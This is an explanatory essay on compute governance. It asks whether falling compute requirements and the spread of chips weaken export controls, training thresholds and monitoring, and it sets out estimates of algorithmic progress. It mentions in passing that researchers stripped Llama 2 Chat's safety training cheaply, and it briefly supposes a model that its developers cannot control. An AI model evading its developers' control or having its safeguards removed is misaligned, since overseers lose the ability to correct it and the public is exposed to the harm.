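# Does Compute Governance Lose Leverage as AI Algorithms Become More Efficient?

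## What is compute governance, and why might it work best now?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the chips and computing power that developers need to build and run it. "Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and can mean either a stock of chips or the number of calculations they carry out. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to slow its rival's progress, and for a while it made companies report their largest projects so that it would have early warning of powerful new systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for going further.

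Some supporters of compute governance also think it will become less effective over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer calculations, and chips keep spreading, so a government that can control a dangerous capability today may be unable to in five years. How developers make these systems partly determines whether that is right and whether it is a reason to hurry.

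### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly measures the model's mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The first stage of training uses the most computing power. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Inference happens after training, when someone gives the finished model a question or a task and the model computes a response.

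The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the FLOP used on a model to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in FLOP per second then corresponds to the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, would need more than 10,000 years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) at 30% of its peak speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Forty thousand of them would need about three months. The largest run known to the research group Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Bengio and colleagues put the computing bill for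 a frontier run at around $500 million.

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI progress, along with data and algorithms. Data is the text, images and other material that the model learns from, some of it now artificial. Algorithms are the design of the network and the method for adjusting its weights. These inputs partly substitute for one another, which is why it is uncertain whether control over compute will give lasting leverage. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Researchers call the capability a developer gets per FLOP of training "algorithmic efficiency", and they often include gains from better data.

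### Why regulators reach for the chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. The first is that it is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a large grid connection. A training algorithm is code and a few people's know-how, and a dataset is files on a disk, so neither shows up on a satellite image. However, satellite images can't show what work is going on inside the building, and most large data centres also do a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

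Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are not excludable once they are public, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and the original owner can't recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, look up their specifications and work out what a cluster could train. There is no comparable unit for the quality of a training method or the talent of the people who devise it. This advantage is somewhat limited because there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that most estimates cover only the final run of the first training stage, while the EU's AI Act also counts later refinement and the generation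 of synthetic data.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. A government that can influence a few firms can therefore influence nearly every new advanced chip. Data has no such bottleneck, and any competent research group can develop a new algorithm.

Sastry and colleagues rated each input on these properties, and the finished model too:

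| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from people arguing for compute governance, and the gap between compute and the other inputs may be narrower than the table suggests. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, which makes algorithms harder to copy. Still, chips are physical objects that customs officers can inspect, and it is hard to think of another input for which that is true.

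The last column shows why so much of the interest is in training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once such a model is released, a regulator has to find small clusters instead of giant ones.

### The levers

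The most familiar legal tool is a threshold for training compute. Developers who exceed it must notify the government, assess the model's risks or report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act works this way, and so did a 2023 US executive order until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that these regimes rely on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

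Export controls ban sales of advanced chips and the machines used to make them to particular countries, or require a license for those sales. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), US policy has recently moved from mainly restricting chips to a tiered review of chip sales, while actively promoting American AI exports.

Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, so those providers are well placed to monitor how the chips are used. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would require them to verify who rents large amounts of compute and to report the biggest jobs. Ansari notes that customers could evade these rules by splitting the work among several providers or countries.

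Monitored data centres are a much more demanding idea. In the regime Barnett describes, states prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all sizeable clusters into facilities that inspectors can watch, and track new chips from the factory to ensure they go only to those facilities. Such regimes are still only proposals, and the proposals differ a lot. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four specify a ceiling on training compute, and these ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

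Governments can also provide compute. The United States, Britain and the EU all fund public computing for AI, partly so that academics can do work they couldn't otherwise afford, and a government could reserve some of it for defensive research. Unlike the other levers, this one offers something people want, so nobody has a reason to evade it. As training gets cheaper, the same public budget also pays for more of it.

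### The argument that leverage is shrinking

The case for thinking that the other levers work best now can be laid out in six steps.

1. A dangerous capability currently takes a very large training run to produce.
2. A run of that size needs scarce chips that governments can trace.
3. The compute needed for any given capability falls each year.
4. Chips spread to more owners and more countries.
5. So control over that capability weakens.
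6. So controls are worth more if governments set them up early.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recently made a version of this argument. He worries about AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or help build others that could. In the most extreme case he imagines, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train such a system, and compute governance would then probably be infeasible.

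Premise (1) is well supported for general-purpose systems but less so for others. AlphaFold 2 reached superhuman performance at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10²³ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. AlphaFold isn't a weapon, but a specialised biological model built as one might need no more compute. Modifying an existing model can take even fewer resources. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which anyone could download, with $200 and one chip. *Beyond Training* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that some techniques reach frontier capabilities through extra computation at inference, without any additional training compute. These cases don't refute the premise, but they do mean that compute controls never covered every danger, even at their strongest.

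Premise (2) is fairly accurate today. Barnett says that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

The proponents of compute governance conceded (3) to (5) at the start. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that controls work better when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using it requires a large data centre. They said long-run trends were slowly weakening all three conditions, making compute "somewhat less governable" each year, but were unsure how long the trends would last.

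In their view, how much this matters depends on whether the worry is about relative or absolute capability. Matching GPT-4 takes less compute every year, but building the best model takes more as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, and a regulator can still oversee the few companies that can afford those runs. Efficiency gains help newcomers reach existing capabilities and help the biggest spenders reach new ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. A government that mainly fears whoever is furthest ahead could therefore keep much of its leverage. If it fears that any group at all might get help designing a pathogen, supervising the leaders does little to protect against that once many others can afford to build a model with that capability.

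Which fear is justified probably depends on the subject. Pilz and colleagues suggest that in cybersecurity the owners of better models could find and fix flaws before weaker models exploit them, whereas biotechnology may heavily favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. The relative view also depends on conditions that may not last. Sastry and colleagues say the picture could change if scaling stops producing better models, or if developers learn to spread a large training run over many small sites.

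### Does weakening leverage mean acting early?

Even if (5) is true, (6) doesn't follow, as an invented example shows. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, the requirement falls threefold a year, and regulators can reliably detect any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The requirement drops below that threshold in a little over four years, whenever they legislate. A law that takes effect today covers all four years, while one that takes effect in year three covers only the last. The early law offers more protection only if someone would otherwise have trained the model before year three. If no developer could, both laws protect the same final year, and the early one requires three extra years of compliance.

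Acting early can also use up leverage. Sastry and colleagues report that some critics of the 2022 US chip controls thought Washington had moved too soon and should have kept China dependent on a supply chain that democracies dominate. Others reply that China was working towards its own supply chain long before the controls. More generally, governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, though waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma".

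Controls also don't have to be the main response. Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread, and they expect oversight of the largest developers to address the worst risks "at least for a time". Much of their advice is about using that time to prepare defences. That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from (5), but it differs from (6).

So the argument needs another premise. Barnett's is that some losses are close to irreversible and that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. Governments can't easily recall widely scattered chips, and there is no known way to verify that every copy of a model is gone. This is a reason for caution under uncertainty, and it would carry some weight even if efficiency gains turned out to be slow.

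Lead time is another reason to act early. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become sufficiently widespread. That total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the whole window in the invented example, so a government that waited for the danger to appear would get no benefit from the chips. Lead time is a much weaker reason to hurry a reporting duty, which needs no new hardware.

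## How do efficiency gains reduce a government's leverage?

An efficiency gain reduces the number of chips needed for a given result, so more people could get that result without a regulator noticing, even if no chips change hands. The gain also helps the companies that are already furthest ahead, so its overall effect on leverage isn't obvious. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model that tracks both effects.

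### From dollars to performance

The model starts with a sum of money, i, that a developer spends on computing. Hardware turns the money into operations, and the function fₕ gives the number of operations the money buys. The training algorithm turns those operations into performance, and the function fₐ gives the performance that results. So

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Performance, p, is what a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of unfamiliar text. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, which are what a model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Capabilities tend to rise with performance, but they sometimes appear abruptly and are harder to forecast.

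Both functions improve with time, because chips do more per dollar and researchers find better training methods. The same investment i therefore yields a higher performance p next year, which is the performance effect. Because last year's budget now buys more than last year's performance, a smaller budget is enough to match that performance, provided performance rises smoothly with spending. This fall in the cost of reaching a given p is the access effect. For example, training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

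Both effects come from an earlier paper about data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. In it, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) found it only partly true that companies with little data would catch up if AI needed less of it. Companies with a lot of data would improve too, and they often had more to gain, since a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users.

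Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the investor gets there first, then the company, then the individual. By then the investor's models are far better than Capability X requires. The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. They accept that none of this is quite true. Leading developers have raised their spending and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap, but some also publish their models' weights, which lets others avoid the cost of training.

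### How long until a small cluster is enough?

The model gives the direction of change but not its speed, for which some arithmetic is useful. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor g every year. The time until it falls to some lower level C is

t = ln(10²⁶ / C) / ln g

One level to consider is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the original. Another is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a year at 40% of their peak speed. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers. Estimates of g vary widely, so the table uses three values.

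| Yearly fall in requirement (g) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s running for a year are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The details of the cluster don't change these figures much. If it runs at 30% of peak speed instead of 40%, the dates in the last column are at most three months later. The value of g matters much more, at least at the low end. Raising g from 3 to 10 halves the time available, while raising it from 10 to 20 takes off only a few more months.

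By the same formula, a regulator that learns to detect training runs a tenth as large gains an extra ln 10 / ln g years before the requirement falls below the new limit too. That is about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10.

The table includes only efficiency gains from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023. If that continues, the money that buys 16 H100s today will buy enough computing power in about 4.2 years at g = 3, or 2.3 years at g = 10.

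A developer that can't buy newer chips still benefits from better algorithms if they are public. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that developers limited to older, export-compliant chips could pay roughly ten times as much for training by 2027. It still expected them to reproduce frontier capabilities with a delay of only two to three years.

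This calculation assumes that g stays constant over a hundredfold or five-hundredfold reduction, but it may not. The calculation shows only how quickly a government could lose leverage if progress continued at its current rate.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

The compute used for frontier training runs is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and better chips contribute a factor of 1.49, which together give 5.2-fold growth in compute. The recent part of the trend is less certain because little data on closed models has been available since early 2025.

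Now suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute. Both grow their compute fivefold a year, and both benefit equally from better algorithms. Adjusted for those algorithms, each developer's compute grows by a factor of 5g a year. The follower reaches the leader's current position once its own adjusted compute has grown tenfold, which takes

ln 10 / ln(5g) years.

The lag is about 10 months at g = 3 and 7 months at g = 10. The formula doesn't include the date, so the lag stays the same if the ratio between the leader and the follower does. The follower keeps getting each capability some months after the leader.

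This gives a rough estimate of how long a chip embargo delays a rival. At g = 3, cutting the rival's compute to a tenth of the leader's delays the rival by 10 months, and cutting it to a hundredth causes a 20-month delay, because each further tenfold cut adds the same amount. Faster algorithmic progress shortens these delays, but at a constant rate of progress they don't shrink over time.

A developer with a flat budget does worse than the follower in this example, because it gets better algorithms and cheaper chips but not the 3.5-fold annual rise in spending. If it starts even with the leader and g is 3, it needs about nine years to reach the level the leader reaches in five. The gap between rich and poor developers can therefore grow despite the access effect, as long as the rich keep increasing their spending.

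Developers may not be able to keep increasing training compute fourfold each year. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that the top developers could absorb most of the world's spare AI compute within a few years. After that, fourfold annual growth would require the industry's capital spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

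A slowdown in compute growth would lengthen the follower's lag. At g = 3, if both developers' compute only doubled each year, a tenfold difference would put the follower 15 months behind instead of 10, because it would take longer to grow tenfold. The first calculation wouldn't change, because it depends on how fast the requirement falls, not on the size of the leader's next run.

### Controlling the frontier and controlling a danger

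At g = 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today becomes attainable in less than a year for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, and in less than six years for someone with 16 H100s. A government with authority over the biggest clusters can still influence who reaches new capabilities first and what testing they do before release, but its influence over the older capability keeps shrinking.

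The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls these "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". She compares controlling the second kind to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become both more invasive and less effective. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build a world-class cluster.

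Governments lose leverage as more organisations become able to develop advanced AI, even if individuals still can't do so at home. A regulator can negotiate with five companies, audit them and notice when one stops cooperating. That is much harder with five hundred, some of them in countries that don't want to help. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that attempts to control how AI spreads become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

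The frontier still matters for fixed dangers as a source of warning. If the largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, a government that oversees them can learn about it before most other people can build it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between the first developers reaching a capability and others gaining access to it a "critical period". This period is useful only if someone tests for the capability. Developers sometimes release a model before they discover what it can do, and part of the period has passed by the time they find out.

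### When does a lead protect anyone?

Whether the leader benefits from staying ahead depends on what better performance is useful for.

Sometimes an AI system's performance has little room left to improve, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a much larger budget barely improves them. Near a ceiling, efficiency gains add little to the leaders' performance (the performance effect) but still help more developers reach that level (the access effect), so everyone else catches up.

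Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar could happen to language models generally. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at the same budget but increases it about 3.6-fold a year. Both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms. The paper uses a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls towards a floor as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor. The bigger spender's error falls faster at first, but it soon has little left to remove, and the gap between the two developers narrows. On the paper's main assumptions, the gap peaks a little over three years after the start. With an older estimate of the scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

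Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", during which regulation can focus on a few developers. Their result depends on models learning from a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. There is little sign of a general ceiling so far. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models spend extra computation working through a problem. Models that don't do this improved by 6 points a year.

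Whether the gap closes also depends on how it is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap eventually closes even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The same ability can often be measured either way. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy has gained less than one percentage point. But as Tucker and colleagues pointed out, it now completes an average of 999 tasks before its first error, up from 99, which is a tenfold improvement for someone who needs a long series of steps to go right.

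Many of the dangers that worry governments seem to grow little once AI models reach a certain level of capability. For example, once a model can reliably guide a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen, most of the harm is already possible, and a better model adds comparatively little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for such capabilities, restricting compute delays a rival or a criminal but doesn't stop them permanently. They don't think every danger is like this, since an attacker may keep benefiting from hitting more targets at once or adapting faster to a defender.

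Contests are different because a small advantage can decide them. In algorithmic trading, a program that is slightly faster than its competitors can take most of the profit. A leader may therefore keep winning long after its absolute advantage has become tiny. Efficiency gains that help everyone equally also leave the ranking unchanged. If a government is concerned about a military or intelligence contest with another state, leverage over relative compute can be useful for as long as the contest lasts.

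In chess, the value of extra compute depends on the opponent. A stronger engine will generally beat a weaker one, so engine developers still have a reason to want more compute. Against human players the extra strength is wasted, because any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. The same applies to attacks on society. An attacker with an older model may get nowhere against a target that keeps improving along with the best models, but the older model is enough if the target doesn't improve.

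So the leader's advantage protects people only if someone turns it into a working defence. Even in cybersecurity, where a better model can find flaws first, somebody still has to repair the affected systems. Automated defences may also need access to sensitive networks and legal permission to act without waiting for a human. In biology, Pilz and colleagues note, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly weaker one. Leaders could partly compensate by running many more copies of their models, because they have compute that an attacker probably lacks. The extra copies would help search a large body of code for flaws, but they wouldn't make a vaccine trial much quicker.

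A model that its own developers can't control is an even harder case. The leading company might recognise the problem and decline to deploy the model, but the access effect would keep lowering the cost of building another one until someone less careful could afford it. A better model wouldn't provide a defence if it was also uncontrollable.

### Do efficiency gains reduce demand for chips?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, many commentators concluded that the frontier would become less dependent on compute too. R1 was built on V3, which had matched comparable systems with about a tenth of their training compute, so they thought developers might buy fewer chips.

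An essay Epoch AI published soon afterwards argues the opposite. Better algorithms make very large training runs a better investment, because developers can expect more performance from them. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so businesses buy more of them. Whether total spending rises depends on how readily buyers replace other things, especially human labour, with AI. If they do so readily enough, a fall in the price of AI increases the share of the economy that goes to computing. The essay doesn't rely on the common analogy with the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. That doesn't always happen. Better fuel economy, for example, has mostly just made driving cheaper.

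The evidence so far is consistent with the essay. Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year, and spending has kept growing since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Efficiency gains therefore don't necessarily reduce spending, but this evidence doesn't show that they caused the increase, since competition and rising revenue would also have led companies to buy more chips.

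Spending on computers has leveled off before. Computers became vastly cheaper during the twentieth century, while their share of US economic output rose to about 1% in 2000. The share then fell, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. AI could follow the same path if it stalls at roughly the level of a good chatbot, but the essay predicts that it will automate a large part of human work. Spending would then have room to grow enormously, since US wages come to about 60% of national output and computing hardware to about 0.6%.

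If spending keeps rising, it would help governments oversee the frontier, because the leading developers will need ever larger clusters, and the extra chips, power and outside money are hard to hide. A country cut off from advanced chips would also find it harder to compete for the lead, however good its algorithms were, because the leaders could run similar algorithms on more hardware.

The argument does not apply to control of a fixed capability. A system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less next year whether the leader spends $500 million or $50 billion on its next run, and larger budgets may even pay for research that makes the requirement fall faster. The type of efficiency gain also matters. DeepSeek's changes to its model design should help at the largest scales, so they give leaders a reason to spend more. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger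 one, mostly helps other developers reproduce what already exists, so it adds to the access effect but does little to advance the frontier.

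## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The calculations above depend heavily on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and nobody knows g well. Recent estimates range from about 1.6 to about 60. For a developer trying to match an existing model, the best guess is probably near 10, but 3 and 30 are both easy to defend.

Some of this spread is measurement error. The rest arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities, only some of which a government can use to estimate how long it can control a capability.

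### Lines and scaling laws

Ideally, researchers would run training methods from different years at the same large scale. That would be very expensive, so they mostly rely on records of models that companies have already built. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of its performance.

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and plot those models' training compute against their release dates. The steepness of the line through the points gives g.

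Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked this decline for image recognition. They started with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and retrained later designs from public code until each matched its accuracy. The most efficient design from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year. Small choices affected the result even in this fairly controlled comparison. AlexNet reached nearly all of its final accuracy in the first 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping its training there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold.

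The alternative is to fit one equation, a scaling law, to every model at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a widely used one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants. To allow for progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

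L = E + A / (N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

If a and b are positive, a 2023 model has the same loss as a larger 2013 model trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of g = e^(a + b) each year.

Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round it to 3. Bengio and colleagues give a similar range of two- to sixfold a year. A later calculation with updated data gave a wider interval of 1.5 to 64.

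Fitting a scaling law uses information from every model, while fitting a line depends on the few that set records. The drawback is that g is whatever improvement the equation can't attribute to bigger models and more data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any mistake in the equation therefore ends up in g. According to the paper, the usual equation has at least one mistake, because past improvements have mostly helped large training runs more than small ones.

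Different methods can give different answers for the same task. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a scaling law to image recognition and found that the compute needed halved about every nine months. That is a 2.5-fold fall each year, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu thought part of the difference came from software that helps chips carry out standard operations faster, which Hernandez and Brown might have missed by counting operations.

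### What newer studies find

Predicting the next word is very different from the capabilities that worry governments. Newer studies mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that ability, C, rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

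C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families. Meta trained each family at several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

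This result is sensitive to k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a g of 4, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and it isn't clear why they differ so much. An ordinary regression of ability on compute and release date also gives 20, and lines fitted at ten levels of ability give a median of 10. Estimating k from all the models together gives a g of about 3, but this is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so some of the improvement from better recipes is counted as an effect of compute.

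In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher, Barnett's colleague at MIRI, measured ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher fitted a line to the fall in training compute needed to reach each of twelve scores on the index. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a mean that gives more weight to scores with better data falls nearly 60-fold. After considering slower estimates from other studies, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in September 2025. At 20-fold a year, a developer could match it a year later with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what the 16 H100s in the earlier example could perform in a year.

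Anson Ho of Epoch AI, lead author of both the 2024 scaling-law paper and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The guess covers all of training, including the refinement after the first stage, and Ho says it might change from day to day.

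*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025, all scored on one benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the early and late parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the smallest training run with which a major developer reached a modest score shrank 50-fold, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year. The same data can therefore produce both Scher's high figure and the older low ones, depending on whether the researcher measures typical progress or the most efficient model anyone built.

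*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Hans Gundlach, 2026) gives the lowest recent figure. It finds that the operations needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss have fallen about 1.6-fold a year, compared with GPT-2's original training. The figure comes from a public contest to reach that loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants all use the same text, and the model has to stay about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The result is close to a pure measure of better algorithms, but it excludes gains from better data and from getting the same ability out of a smaller model, two of the main ways developers save compute. Some of the contestants' techniques also probably don't work on larger models.

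| Study | What it measures | g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, scaling law | 2.5 | 1.4–10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, model families | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 across families |
| *Rosetta Stone*, regression | 38 benchmarks | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
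| *Rosetta Stone*, lines | 38 benchmarks | 10 | 2–400 across levels |
| Scher, lines | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) | 2–30,000 across levels |
| Scher, overall guess | All evidence | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho, overall guess | All evidence | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods the industry shares | 3.5 | – |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | – |

Work from later in 2026 mostly reuses these numbers. In August, Barnett quoted a range of 3 to 60. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled several older estimates, including one that better algorithms cut the price of running an open-weight model of fixed ability by about 3.2-fold a year. The paper treats the similarity between this inference figure and the 2024 training figure as a sign that the two agree, but it may be a coincidence, since a company can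 make a model cheaper to run by spending more compute on training it.

### Why the estimates disagree

A trend line drawn through only a few models can give a misleading rate. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later. GPT-5 performed about as well but took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls fivefold a month, which the *Rosetta Stone* paper points out is 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. At that rate, a year later a single H100 could train a model that matches Grok 4 in an hour and a half.

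Two companies with different methods and budgets happened to release similar models at almost the same time, so the line's slope reflects the difference between the companies, not a fivefold saving discovered in that month. If the releases had been a year apart, the same two models would have given an unremarkable fivefold fall over the year. Scher had a similar problem with Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a week apart and reached the same score level with very different amounts of compute. The line at that level covers seven months and falls at a rate of 30,000-fold a year.

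Lines that cover longer periods are more reliable. GPT-4 was probably the first model to score above 20 on Scher's index. The line at that level starts with GPT-4's release, covers 28 months and eight models, and falls about ninefold a year. It is arguably the best single line in the data, but even this line depends on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, because OpenAI never published the figure. If Scher counts only the models with the firmest compute estimates, the line at the same level starts in July 2024 and falls 40-fold a year.

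Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, which causes problems throughout this literature. Outsiders have to estimate it from model size, training data, hardware or cost, and the most advanced models are often missing from the datasets altogether. Fitting a trend line makes the errors worse, because a model with underestimated compute looks like a new efficiency record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong figures for a couple of models. Governments could fix much of this by requiring developers to report training compute, even if they did nothing else with the numbers.

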